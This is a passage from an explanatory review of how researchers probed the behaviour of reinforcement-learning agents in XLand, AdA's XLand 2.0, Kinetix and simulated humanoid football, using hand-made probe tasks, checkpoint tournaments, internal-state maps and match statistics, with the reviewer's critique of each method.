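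On the generated test set, the final agent scored 82 per cent at the 10th percentile and 112 per cent at the median. Scores could exceed 100 per cent because the reference players for this set stayed the same while the agents improved. The agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of the tasks. Nearly all the other tasks required it to make the co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which the authors consider impossible even for a human when the co-player does not cooperate.

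Percentiles show breadth much better than an average does, but they are still scores and don't show how the agents played. To learn that, the researchers had to look at the hand-made tasks.

### What changed between two generations

Training ran in five stages, called generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, then continued training on its own. Stooke and colleagues compared the final agents of generations 4 and 5 on several hand-made tasks.

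| Task | Generation 4 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | takes the opponent's cube but often cannot find the way home; opponents often tag it | usually brings the cube home |
| Hide-and-seek, as hider | moves somewhat randomly, with sudden turns | moves away from the seeker, often up a ramp to the far side of a platform |
| Hide-and-seek, as seeker | finds the hider, then stands still | follows the hider closely and rarely loses sight of it |
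| King of the Hill | holds the hilltop, but sometimes gets stuck in a loop on the way | reaches the hilltop more reliably |
| Stop Rolling | lifts the ball and drops it, again and again | throws the ball up the slope and blocks it with its body |

In the Stop Rolling task, the agent earns reward while the ball is neither touching the bottom floor nor in the agent's grip. The obvious solution is to keep the ball on the slope. The older agent instead dropped the ball repeatedly and earned a little reward during each fall. The newer agent often pinned the ball against a wall and then earned reward for the rest of the episode without moving.

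Another task was a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured balls. The co-player always goes for the yellow ball, and holding the purple ball counters yellow. Neither agent deliberately sought the purple ball. The older agent picked up a ball more or less at random, while the newer one found a solution the rules did not suggest, taking the yellow ball from its opponent and keeping it. A test that counted only how often the agent picked up purple would have scored the newer agent as a failure.

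All these descriptions come from watching play. The authors write "often" and "usually" but do not say how many episodes they watched or whether the viewers knew which agent they were seeing. Most of the differences would have been easy to measure, such as the share of captured cubes that reach home or how long a seeker keeps the hider in view. The comparison also covers only the end points of two generations, so it cannot show when during generation 5 the agent changed its method.

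### Thirteen checkpoints play each other

To examine timing more closely, the researchers saved the generation 5 agent every 10 billion training steps, which gave 13 checkpoints. Every checkpoint then played every checkpoint, including itself, in three probe games, for a total of $13^2 = 169$ pairings per game and 1,000 episodes per pairing. In hide-and-seek and in Chicken, described below, each of a pairing's episodes took place in a different world, so that no single layout could determine the result. According to the paper's general description, the conflict-avoidance game also used a different world for each episode, but according to its appendix, that game used a single world, repeated 1,000 times.

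In ordinary play, the agent and co-player change together, which makes the resulting statistics harder to interpret. A full tournament addresses this by making it possible to hold the co-player fixed and vary the agent, or the reverse. The checkpoints had also never played each other during training, when the agent's only co-players came from earlier generations and the two trivial policies, so no checkpoint could have learned a trick against another.

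In hide-and-seek, later checkpoints played both roles better than earlier ones, and the agent did not forget how to beat older opponents. Stooke and colleagues also computed a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of checkpoints for each role that neither side could improve on by changing only its own mixture. At first the best seeker remained checkpoint 1 while the best hider was always the newest checkpoint, which suggests that hiding was improving and seeking was not. Later the hider's equilibrium stopped changing while the seeker's moved to newer checkpoints, and the two roles alternated in this way several times.

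This looks like the alternation in OpenAI's experiment, where each team was responding to the other. In XLand, however, hide-and-seek was not a training game and the checkpoints never trained together. The authors suppose that the improvements came from skills learned in other games, some of which included the goal of seeing another player. The tournament can date these improvements to within 10 billion steps, but it measures only the score in this game, so it cannot show what they were.

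**Conflict avoidance.** The second game was built to test the hypothesis that, as training progressed, agents would come to avoid conflict when they had another way to reach their goal. One player must put either the purple or the yellow ball on the orange floor, while the other must put the yellow ball on the grey floor. The players start equally far from both balls and can see all the floors, so distance and the need to explore give the first player no reason to prefer one ball. The first player can therefore avoid a conflict over the yellow ball by choosing the purple one.

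When checkpoints played copies of themselves, the first player took the purple ball more and more often as training went on. Its return (total reward for the episode) did not rise to match. The probe detected this change because researchers had anticipated it and built a game to show it.

Avoiding conflict may have helped the agent even though its return stayed level. The early checkpoints, which did not avoid conflict, earned less and less against later ones, presumably because the later ones were better at winning the yellow ball. In games between copies, the opponent also becomes stronger with training, so an agent that kept fighting might have earned less. Avoidance may have prevented that loss, although general improvement in the agent's skills could have done so too.

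The contested ball was always yellow and the world was always the same, so an agent that had developed a preference for purple, or for one side of the room, would produce the same curve as an agent that responded to where its opponent was heading. Swapping the colours, or replacing the opponent with a player that never moves, would separate these explanations, but the paper describes no such control.

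**Chicken.** The third game is modelled on a standard problem in game theory, in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. The intended payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other dominates |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Player dominates** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is the player's payoff. Dominating gives the highest payoff if the other player cooperates, but if both try to dominate, both get nothing. XLand has no direct way to set payoffs, so the researchers expressed them as options. A player has two options for dominating. Both require it to see the yellow pyramid while the opponent does not, and each also requires a clear line between a different pair of objects. The one option for cooperating requires the player to let the opponent see the pyramid, with a different arrangement of objects.

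This translation is imperfect because XLand gives at most one point per step, however many options are satisfied. The payoff of 2 therefore means there are two ways to earn the point, which makes dominating easier but does not double the reward. It is uncertain how closely the agents' incentives matched Chicken.

As training went on, checkpoints became more cooperative against copies of themselves and more dominant against very early checkpoints. The proposed explanation is that cooperation needs two capable players. The rules support this, because the cooperative option gives reward only while the opponent is looking at the pyramid, and a weak player that wanders about will often be looking elsewhere. Later agents may therefore have dominated beginners because that was the option they could satisfy. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) also found cooperation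 after training against varied co-players, without any special mechanism for it, so the rise in cooperation between equally trained agents is plausible.

### A ramp made from a slab

The best-known behaviour in XLand came from a probe task about tool use. The agent has to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor, but there is no ramp. The world generator never produced such a situation in training, because it made sure that players could reach the places they needed.

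In the episode that Stooke and colleagues describe, the agent moves round the raised block as if looking for a way up, then begins to throw objects about. After around five seconds, a slab lands with one end on the upper floor, and the agent freezes it in place. The agent's estimate of future reward jumps when the pyramid comes into view beyond the slab. It then walks up the slab and reaches its goal.

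The XLand paper suggests that the agent may have thrown the objects to look for a ramp hidden under them, or that it may have a general habit of disturbing its surroundings when it does not know what to do. Another example in the paper fits the second explanation. The agent had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near both others while the black and yellow ones were apart. It repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and reshuffled them. After about 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement by chance, looked again, and stopped. It could not see its reward, so it must have recognised from the image that the goal was satisfied, or at least that this arrangement was worth keeping.

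On this account, chance put the slab in the right place and the agent recognised the opportunity. The freezing is harder to attribute to chance, because the gadget works for only five seconds and the agent used that time to climb. But one episode is weak evidence, particularly when the researchers selected it. DeepMind's announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), shows agents getting to the same pyramid in several different ways. It says that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but occur consistently. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives the share of attempts in which the agent built a ramp. Comparing that share with the share for early checkpoints would show whether the agent had become better at building ramps or only more active.

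The paper's list of results conflicts with the videos. It marks Tool Use Climb 1, in which the agent must use objects to reach a higher floor, as a task where the agent never earned any reward. *Did they or didn't they learn tool use*, an online question about the paper, raised this conflict and asked whether DeepMind had cherry-picked the videos. The questioner then noticed that DeepMind's charts show some success on a tool-use task and guessed that the agent could build one ramp but not several. The list may also contain a mistake. The videos do show that the agent sometimes climbed on objects it had placed, but not how reliably it did so.

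The designers evidently expected some kind of tool use, since they built a world that needed it. They discovered the throwing and freezing only by watching what happened in it.

### Failures, changed goals and fine-tuning

In tasks with a chasm between the agent and its target, the agent needed to build a bridge, but it usually walked into the chasm and could not get out. No training world had contained an inescapable place, and the authors suggest that the agent behaved as if it could not be trapped. The text again differs slightly from the results list, in which the agent earned some reward on the narrower of two gaps. The agent also failed when it needed several ramps to climb several floors.

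A third failure came in Make Follow, where the agent earns reward when its co-player stands on a certain floor. The co-player's policy is to follow the agent, so the agent only has to walk there, but it never did. It could not see the co-player's goal, so it would have had to try moving and notice that the co-player followed. The agent apparently did not experiment with players in this way, though it experimented freely with cubes.

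A zero-shot failure like this does not show how close the agent was to success, so the researchers also tried fine-tuning, or training the agent a little more on the task itself. After 100 million steps, about 30 minutes of training, it reliably led the follower to the floor. Across a selection of hand-made tasks, the original agent earned 39 per cent of the 900-point maximum with no extra training, and the fine-tuned agent earned 77 per cent. Agents trained from scratch for the same time as the fine-tuning earned 9 per cent overall and nothing on most of the tasks.

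This is a much larger head start than OpenAI found in its transfer tests. One reason may be that XLand's tasks were too hard for an untrained network to learn in the time allowed, whereas the untrained network caught up on OpenAI's Shelter Construction task. The XLand comparison also has no control like OpenAI's exploring agents, so part of the advantage may come from being able to see, walk and pick things up.

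The team also changed the agent's goal in the middle of an episode, which never happened in training. On 500 simple tasks with co-players that stood still, the agent did almost as well after the switch as an agent whose memory the team wiped at the switch, so plans from the first goal did not interfere. The team credits the network's design, in which the memory processes what the agent sees without knowing the goal, and a later component, the goal-attention module, combines the memory's output with the goal.

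### A map of internal states

To examine the network's internal states, Stooke and colleagues used Kohonen maps, which arrange complicated data on a flat surface so that similar items lie close together. According to the appendix, they recorded the agent's activations at 60 moments in each of 3,000 episodes, or 180,000 states in total, but the main text gives 30,000 episodes. They made separate maps for the memory, the component that processes the goal, and the goal-attention module.

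Each map has 900 units arranged on a disc. Each unit also has a position in the much larger space of activations. For each recorded state, the algorithm finds the nearest unit and moves it and its neighbours on the disc a little towards that state. After many repetitions, neighbouring units represent similar internal states. The algorithm receives no labels.

The labels come afterwards. For a property such as "the agent is holding an object", the researchers calculate for each unit the share of its states in which the property is true. A simple classifier then answers "yes" for every state whose unit has a share above some threshold, and they choose the threshold that works best. They measure the classifier by its balanced accuracy:

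$$\text{BAC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP}+\text{FN}} + \frac{\text{TN}}{\text{TN}+\text{FP}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the share of true cases that the classifier gets right (TP are true positives, FN false negatives), and the second is the share of false cases it gets right. Suppose the agent is holding something in 100 of 1,000 states. A classifier that always answers "no" is right 90 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5. One that recognises 85 of the 100 positive cases and 720 of the 900 negative ones has a balanced accuracy of (0.85 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.825. In the XLand paper, a property counts as represented if the balanced accuracy is at least 0.8, so this property would qualify.

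Several properties passed in some components and failed in others. The memory and the goal-attention module both carried information on whether it was early in the episode and whether the agent was holding an object. The goal component, which receives no images, carried neither. It did distinguish goals with one option from goals with several, but this information did not reach the goal-attention module. "Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" concludes that the later stages probably do not need it.

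The agent's internal states also revealed whether its goal was currently satisfied. This result is more impressive because the reward was not among the agent's inputs, and it fits the episode in which the agent stopped shuffling the cubes. Probing failed everywhere for one property, which the authors call knowing the entire state. They take this to mean that the agent attends mainly to the option it is pursuing and neglects the others. Their definition makes this less certain, because the property is true when the network's built-in predictor gets every statement in the goal right. The test therefore measures whether the activations reveal that all the predictions are correct, and an agent could represent the other options well without representing how accurate its predictions about them are.

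A failed test is also weak evidence that a property is absent from the activations, because projecting them onto a flat disc discards a lot of information. A concept probe fitted directly to the activations might recover a property that the map has lost. The analysis also can't show when a property emerged during training, because the researchers applied it only to the trained agent and not to the 13 checkpoints.

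The map is partly a discovery method, since it groups internal states without a list of properties to look for, but the researchers mostly used it to look up properties they had already named. One exception came from the ramp episode, where they noticed that the map's activity pattern at ten seconds closely resembled the pattern at the end of a different task, in which the agent had just brought a pyramid to a ball. They came to recognise this pattern as a sign that the agent was, in their word, "content". They identified it by eye and did not measure how often it also appears when the agent has not succeeded.

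## The Adaptive Agent's 58 probe tasks

The XLand agent earned no reward in Make Follow, apparently because it never tried walking somewhere to see whether its co-player would follow. DeepMind trained its next agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), on tasks that often require this kind of experiment. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes the agent and 58 hand-made probe tasks, 30 for one player and 28 for two.

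### Hidden rules and repeated trials

AdA's training environment, XLand 2.0, keeps the walled landscapes and coloured objects of the first XLand and adds production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as "a yellow sphere is near a black cube", and a list of new objects, which may be empty. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it vanish and the new ones appear. A task can hide a whole rule from the player, or only one of the objects or the relation between them.

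In a typical training task, the player must trigger a chain of rules to make the object named in its goal. Other rules are dead ends, which produce nothing useful and can use up objects the player needs, so a player that triggers every rule it can find is likely to ruin the task.

Because rules can be hidden, AdA gets several attempts, called trials, at the same task. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and then the world resets to its starting state. The trials together make up one episode, and the agent keeps its memory of earlier trials until the episode ends. Unlike the first XLand agent, AdA also receives its reward as an input, so it can tell which attempts worked.

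In the probe task 3 Spheres Jumbled, only one of three spheres creates the goal object when picked up, and the player has time to reach only one sphere per trial. Even a perfect player has to guess on the first trial, so it succeeds a third of the time. A player that remembers its failures succeeds two thirds of the time on the second trial and always on the third, while a player without memory stays at one third. Because this difference appears only across trials, the researchers studied improvement within an episode.

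AdA's weights do not change during an episode, so this improvement comes from memory alone. The paper uses "zero-shot" only for episodes with a single trial.

### What the designers wanted to see

The designers chose situations that people find intuitive and that call for clearly different behaviour. Most probes have several rules, all hidden.

| Intended behaviour | Example | What the players must do |
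|---|---|---|
| Avoiding dead ends | Irreversible Production | set off the useful rules without the ones that make the task unsolvable |
| Moving things without lifting them | Push, Don't Lift | push cubes with the body, because hidden rules destroy any object the player lifts |
| Completing a long chain | Crafting Pyramid | combine eight objects into four, then two, then one, with no reward on the way |
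| Restraint | Don't Peek | look only at the sky, because looking at an object destroys it and ends the reward |
| Memory | Find the Cube with Teaser | reach a cube that is visible at the start but not from the winding path to it |
| Division of labour | Lemon Eater and Maker | one player turns purple spheres yellow by lifting them, and the other destroys the yellow ones by bumping into them |
| Learning from a partner | Information Asymmetry | complete a two-step task in which only one player knows the rules |

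Many probes have a nearly identical counterpart, which makes their results easier to interpret. For example, Small Workstation has one version with hidden rules and one with visible rules. A player that fails only the hidden version probably has the dexterity for the task but cannot work out the rules.

The four Same Signature tasks take this furthest. They share one world, one goal, one set of objects and the same number of hidden rules, so they look identical at the first step. In one, the player only has to bring together two objects of the same colour. In the others, it must set off three rules, avoid two dead ends, or destroy a black sphere before making the goal object, so no fixed routine can solve all four. According to the website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the team built them to show that these tasks require adaptation.

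To keep the probes out of training, the researchers compared each probe's combination of goal and production rules with the pool of training tasks. If they found a match, they discarded the probe and made another. This ruled out only exact matches, so the training pools, the largest of which contained 500,000 games, could still include a game that differed from a probe only in the colour of one object.

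The researchers also used probe scores to choose the hyperparameters, the training settings that people fix in advance, for their best agent. AdA never trained on the probes, but because of this selection, its probe scores may slightly overstate its ability.

### Scores relative to a fine-tuned agent

As in the first XLand, the researchers normalise rewards, but they now divide by the reward of a version of AdA fine-tuned on the probes themselves:

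$$\text{score}(k) = \frac{R_k}{R^*}$$

Here $R_k$ is AdA's reward in the last trial of an episode with $k$ trials, and $R^*$ is the fine-tuned agent's best last-trial reward with any number of trials up to 13. Suppose $R^*$ is 20. If AdA earns 5 points when it has one trial, and 15 in the last of three, its scores are 0.25 and 0.75. Only the last trial counts, so exploring in the earlier ones doesn't lower the score.

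The measure works badly when the fine-tuned agent fails too. This seems to have happened in at least two probes, Spacer Tool and Transform to Transport, where a fine-tuned agent that was supposed to demonstrate the solution could not find it. Dividing by the reward from a failed attempt gives a number with little meaning. This is a good reason for the paper's use of medians for the whole set, which a few extreme ratios hardly affect, and unadjusted rewards for individual tasks.

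### Wrong Pair Disappears, trial by trial

In this probe, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world has none at the start. One hidden rule turns other objects into a black cube, and another destroys objects needed to make it. The landscape blocks much of the view and has ledges that the player can drop from but not climb back up.

The conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes one of AdA's episodes. In the first trial, the agent runs into the dead end and scores 0. In the second, after 20 seconds of experience, it makes the black cube and scores 13. In the third, it uses a better route and scores 16. Averaged over many episodes, last-trial reward also rises with the number of trials, and with eight trials it comes close to the fine-tuned agent's.

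"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" calls the early trials "hypothesis-driven exploration". The scores show that AdA remembers what happened and uses it, but they are weaker evidence that it plans its experiments. AdA receives the number of remaining trials as an input, and a player that planned its experiments might take more risks in the first of eight trials than when it had only one. AdA's first-trial scores were almost the same in both cases. The paper notes that this may be the best policy for these tasks, and that training may have discouraged AdA from sacrificing early reward, because AdA was rewarded for every trial.

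### Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly

For the two-player probes, the team trained a second agent on half single-player tasks and half cooperative tasks, in which both players have the same goal. Its co-players were earlier copies of itself and, at the start, a player that acted at random.

In Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly, an opaque wall separates two copies of the agent, so each can see only its own half of the world. Two of the three original objects cannot be moved, so the only workable plan is for the copies to pass three objects over the wall in a particular order. Their average reward rises with the number of trials. Across the cooperative tasks, the copies first explore separately or together. Once they find a solution, they shorten their paths and divide the work.

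The researchers tested for division of labour more broadly on 216 generated tasks that one player could solve alone. Two copies of AdA did much better than AdA with a random partner, and the researchers conclude that the copies were sharing the work. However, a random partner can also hurt performance, for instance by triggering a dead-end rule, which would widen the gap between the two pairings. A partner that stood still would have been a cleaner comparison.

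### AdA and 100 human players

The team also gave the 30 single-player probes to 100 people, who first practised on 23 other tasks. Researchers cannot wipe a person's memory and test them again with a different number of trials, as they can with an agent, so each person attempted each probe only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. Every combination of probe and trial count had at least 17 results.

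People and AdA both improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply. This is the basis for the claim that the agent adapts on a human timescale. The players reported lag, a delay between their actions and what they saw, which may have lowered their scores. The authors therefore also rescaled the scores of people and AdA, each by its own group's maximum. The rescaled curves show how quickly each group approached its own best performance, but not which group played better.

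On a few probes, only people or only AdA succeeded. People solved **Spacer Tool**, but AdA did not. The player must bring two objects close together, but lifting them or touching them with its body destroys them. The solution is to push them with a third object, which is a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. The researchers later let AdA observe an expert person's solution through its own camera in the first trial, and it still failed, so its difficulty was not only in coming up with the idea.

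AdA solved **Small Workstation, All Rules Visible**, but people did not. Eight objects stand near the player on a high plateau, and a clumsy touch can knock one over the edge. The player must combine them by triggering five rules, some more than once. The rules are visible, so the main difficulty is handling the objects, which the authors suggest is why people failed. Lag would do the most harm in this kind of task, so the result is weak evidence of how people would do with a responsive set-up.

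### Shortcuts and an unexpected habit

The probe task Crafting Tree, Hidden Shortcut is identical to a task with visible rules except for one extra, hidden rule that allows a faster solution. A player can succeed by following the visible rules, so it can find the faster route only if it keeps experimenting after it has a working method. Comparing rewards on the two versions could reveal whether a player had done so, because the designers knew what the shortcut was.

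Other probes have several solutions, and the score does not show which one the agent used. In Antimatter, the player must ensure that no yellow sphere has a clear line to a black one. It can move the spheres apart, block the line with its body, or bring a yellow and a black sphere into contact, which destroys both. Any other method that worked would also earn reward.

The probes revealed one habit that they were not built to find. Two memory tasks, both called Object Permanence, share a world with a black cube to the left and a yellow cube to the right, and differ only in which cube the player has to reach. With few trials, AdA did worse when the goal was the yellow cube, and it often explored only the left-hand path for several trials in a row. The authors suggest that it had learned during training to prefer either black cubes or objects on its left.

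As in the first XLand's conflict-avoidance game, the results don't show whether the agent prefers a colour or a side. But a single probe would not have revealed the habit, since a low score on the yellow version alone would have looked like poor memory. One demonstration of the right-hand route was enough for AdA to take it reliably from the next trial on.

### Trials are not training steps

The authors believe that AdA acquired this preference during training, but their results cannot show when. They plot each probe's reward against the number of trials, always for an agent that has finished training. Their only curves over training steps combine scores across many tasks to compare training methods.

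The published results would look the same whether AdA began to avoid dead ends suddenly, halfway through training, or improved gradually from the start. The curves over trials cannot distinguish these cases, because they show how the agent uses an ability it already has.

Testing 100 checkpoints on the 30 single-player probes would have added less than 1.5 per cent to the 100 billion steps for which the single-player agent trained. AdA's results vary a lot between attempts, so the researchers averaged 50 repetitions for each combination of task and trial count. This reduced the largest standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.06, about what the usual formula predicts ($0.43/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.06$). They used six trial counts, from 1 to 13, which add up to 32 trials, so one pass through the single-player probes takes 30 × 50 × 32 = 48,000 trials. At no more than 300 steps each, that is at most 14.4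 million steps per checkpoint.

For its first four billion steps, AdA learned partly by imitating a smaller teacher agent that had already trained for 25 billion steps. An ability that appeared in AdA's first checkpoints could have emerged much earlier in the teacher, so a complete history of AdA's abilities would also have to include the teacher's training.

### Later environments and their test levels

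DeepMind did not release XLand, and other groups have since built open environments that run much faster. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *XLand-MiniGrid*, moved production rules and repeated trials to a flat grid. They tested their agents throughout training on 4,096 generated tasks instead of hand-made ones. In one experiment, they kept some goal types out of training and tested agents only on those, and the agents performed much worse. Their curves show when agents improved at unfamiliar goals in general, but they do not identify a particular skill, as a curve for Spacer Tool would.

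*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes a survival game with a fixed list of 65 achievements, ranging from basic to very advanced. Counting how often an agent reaches each one would give 65 behavioural statistics with obvious meanings. However, the agent earns reward for every achievement, so they are training targets, not held-out tests. When every achievement was worth one point, agents usually died soon after entering the dungeons and learned to stay out, so the designers made harder achievements worth up to eight points.

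*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match to a probe suite run throughout training. Its agent controls the motors and thrusters of a simple two-dimensional machine and must make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from red ones. The agent trains on generated levels, and the researchers regularly test it on 74 hand-made levels that it never trains on. They plot its success rate over five billion training steps, both for groups of levels and for each level separately.

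The average for each group rose over training, though slowly and unevenly for the largest levels. The curves for individual levels show that the agent got worse at some of them, including Thrust Control. The paper suggests that the generated levels may have favoured other skills. As with Object Counting in hide-and-seek, such a decline shows up only when each level is tested repeatedly.

To examine how the agent moves, Matthews and colleagues put the blue shape out of reach at the top of the screen, at a random horizontal position, and recorded where the agent steered its machine. Across 2,000 such levels for each type of machine, the trained agent tended to move underneath the target, while a randomly acting agent's position was unrelated to the target's. They ran this test only on an agent that had finished training.

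## A passing test for simulated football players

In the Kinetix study, researchers waited until training had finished to test how the agent steers. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) repeated a small passing test throughout training. They also collected statistics from ordinary matches and measured how strongly each player responded to the ball, its teammate and its opponents.

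### From recorded movements to matches

The game is two-a-side football between simulated humanoids, each with 56 joints to control. There are no fouls, handling the ball is legal, and the ball bounces off the edges of the pitch.

Training had three stages. First, a network learned to imitate an hour and 45 minutes of recorded movement by human footballers, which gave the players a controller for running, turning and getting up. Separate agents then practised four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant target. Finally, the players learned the full game, with a penalty for moving very differently from the drill agents.

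The researchers ran the experiment three times, each time with a new population of 16 players. Each population trained for 80 billion environment steps, which took about six weeks. A team consisted of two copies of the same player. Occasionally, a weak player copied the network of another member of its population and continued with slightly altered training settings.

Players earned reward for goals and for moving the ball quickly towards the opponents' goal. The teammate closer to the ball also earned reward for running towards it. Passing earned no direct reward, although the kicking drill had taught much of the physical skill it requires.

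The researchers used 13 evaluation agents for testing and kept them out of training. These agents ranged from good players to one that acted at random, and they stayed the same throughout training.

### Statistics from ordinary matches

The researchers collected statistics at 16 points in training. Each time, the three players with the highest Elo ratings in a population played 100 matches apiece against the evaluation agents. Some statistics describe basic skills, such as running speed and the share of falls from which a player gets up. Others describe passing, including the share of ball touches that are passes of at least 5 metres.

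The most informative statistic is division of labour, which measures how far teammates avoid crowding round the ball:

$$\text{DOL} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{both teammates are within 2 m of the ball})}{P(\text{at least one teammate is within 2 m of the ball})}$$

Suppose at least one teammate is near the ball in 600 of 1,000 time steps, and both are near it in 90. The division of labour is then 1 − 90/600 = 0.85. Two players who always chase the ball together score close to 0.

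However, a team can get a high value without cooperating. If one player chases the ball while the other lies on the ground at the far end, the statistic is 1. The rewards may also have raised the statistic, since the teammate further from the ball got no reward for running at it.

### Moving one object at a time

Counterfactual policy divergence measures how much a player's choice of action depends on one object, such as the ball or the teammate. The researchers take the starting position of a match, move only that object to a random place, and compare the player's action probabilities before and after. For an object $b$ and a policy $\pi$,

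$$\text{CPD}(\pi, b) = \mathbb{E}_{s_b}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_{b'}|s_b}\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|\phi(s_{b'}))\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\phi(s_b))\big)\big]\Big]$$

Here $s_b$ is the original position, $s_{b'}$ is the position with the object moved, and $\phi$ gives what the player observes. The two $\mathbb{E}$ signs stand for averages over many starting positions and many new places for the object. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a short list of possible actions, it is

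$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose a player is equally likely to turn left or right, but turns left with probability 0.9 after its teammate is moved. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If moving the teammate did not change these probabilities, the divergence would be 0.

The measure shows how much the teammate matters but not in what way, so a player that learns to keep clear of its teammate can score as high as one that learns to pass. It also covers only the first moment of a match, before the player has any memory of what the others have done.

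### The five-second probe task

The probe task is a very short match in which a pass should be a good choice. One attacker, the passer, starts deep in its own half with the ball close by. Its teammate, the receiver, starts near the halfway line, on the left or right wing with equal probability. Two defenders, drawn from the evaluation agents, start in the centre.

The probe score depends on the ball's sideways direction when the passer first touches it and moves it forwards:

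$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sign}(v_y)\,\text{sign}(p_y)$$

Here $v_y$ is the ball's sideways velocity and $p_y$ is the receiver's sideways position at the start. A kick scores 1 if it goes towards the receiver's side and 0 if it goes towards the other side. The attempt scores 0.5 if a defender touches the ball first or the passer's first kick goes backwards. The researchers average the score over many attempts.

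This is a generous test of passing, because the ball doesn't have to reach the receiver, and a kick only slightly to the correct side counts as much as an accurate one. The half points also make an average hard to interpret. A passer would average 60 per cent if it kicked to the correct side in 60 of 100 attempts and to the wrong side in 40, or if it kicked to the correct side in 20 and scored 0.5 in the other 80.

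A second statistic, the pass-value correlation, tests whether the players' networks predict more goals when the ball is heading for the receiver. The researchers set the ball moving towards the left or right of the attacking half and record the network's estimate of future reward from scoring. They correlate this estimate with a number that is 1 if the ball is going to the receiver's side and 0 otherwise. A positive correlation means the network associates balls heading to the receiver's side with goals, whether or not the player can kick the ball there.

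### From ball chasing to coordinated play

The measurements divide training into two phases, with the change at about 1.5 billion steps, or 24 hours.

| Measurement | During the first day | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | rises | much higher; growth slowed after about two weeks |
| Division of labour | falls | above 0.85 |
| Share of passes longer than 10 m | below 20% | about 40% |
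| Influence of the ball compared with the teammate | 40 times as great, after five hours | less than 5 times as great |
| Influence of the ball compared with either opponent | 700 times as great, after five hours | about 10 times as great |
| Probe score | falls below 50% | about 60% |
| Pass-value correlation | negative for about ten hours | 0.2 to 0.4 |

In the first phase, the players learned to run, get up and reach the ball, and both teammates often crowded round it. Later, one player usually went for the ball while the other often ran upfield. The Elo rating rose in both phases, so it could not show that the teammates had first got in each other's way and then stopped.

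Division of labour is the best measure for dating the change, but only because the researchers tested early enough. If they had spaced sixteen checkpoints evenly, the checkpoints would have been 5 billion steps apart, and the first would have come well after the change.

The probe results agree with the other curves but are modest. Even after six weeks of training, the score was only ten points above chance in a situation designed to favour passing. A correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 means the ball's direction accounts for 4 to 16 per cent of the variation in predicted reward from goals. Together with the match statistics, these results are stronger evidence of coordinated play than the probe alone.

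### Why the probe score fell below chance

The receiver is equally likely to be on either wing, so a passer that ignores it should average 50 per cent, even if it always kicks left. A score reliably below 50 per cent means that the ball tended to go to the opposite side from the receiver. The teammate's influence is small early in training, but it can still lower the score, because the score depends only on the side of the kick and a slight but consistent bias away from the receiver is enough.

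A small dip could also come from random variation, which typically moves the average over 100 attempts by about 5 percentage points. But the pass-value correlation was negative in the same period, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

In a footnote, Liu and colleagues suggest that the players were not yet coordinated and acted to avoid obstructing each other. This is plausible because a receiver on the right who was chasing the ball would probably run straight at it, leaving more room on the left.

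Another possible explanation is the reward for running at the ball. A passer that kicked away from the receiver was more likely to remain the closer teammate, and so could keep earning that reward. However, this does not easily explain the negative pass-value correlation, which uses only predicted reward from goals. The passer may also have kicked away from defenders who were moving towards the receiver. Repeating the task with a motionless receiver, and then without defenders, would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper describes neither test.

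The dip therefore suggests that the early players probably did not ignore their teammate, but it does not show why they kicked the other way or that they deliberately refused to pass.

The researchers could see this behaviour only because their score has a meaningful midpoint. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) used an earlier version of the task and counted completed passes and interceptions. A count of passes cannot fall below zero, so it gives the same result for a player that ignores its teammate and one that kicks the ball away from its teammate.

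### What the designers already knew

The 2019 study used much simpler players, each a sphere with two arms and a box for a head. They too began by chasing the ball, then spread out and made more long passes. In the probe task, a checkpoint from 5 billion steps into training always tried to dribble past the defenders alone, while one from 80 billion steps often passed to its teammate, whichever side the teammate was on. In one recorded attempt, the teammate passed the ball straight back.

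So before they trained the humanoids, the researchers already expected the shift to coordinated play. DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* describes the later humanoid result as a similar effect in players that need much more advanced motor control. All three kinds of measurement also existed by 2019, so the researchers did not devise them after watching the humanoids.

However, the same statistics can behave differently when the training method changes. Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2021), in *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch*, trained players in the 2019 environment, first alone, then one against one, and finally in pairs. In the 2019 study, the players' average speed towards the ball rose early and then fell, which looked like the end of ball chasing. In the 2021 study, it rose, dropped sharply and then rose again for the rest of training. The version of the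 method that produced more passes also produced faster running towards the ball, and teams that spread out more did not pass more. Less chasing and more space between teammates are therefore not reliable signs of cooperation on their own.

In one case from the humanoid study, a score was more informative than the behavioural statistics. Liu and colleagues trained other populations with extra rewards for kicking towards a teammate and for spreading out. These players performed worse overall, but most of their behavioural statistics barely changed. The clearest difference was that the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30 per cent more slowly.

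### Measures borrowed from human football

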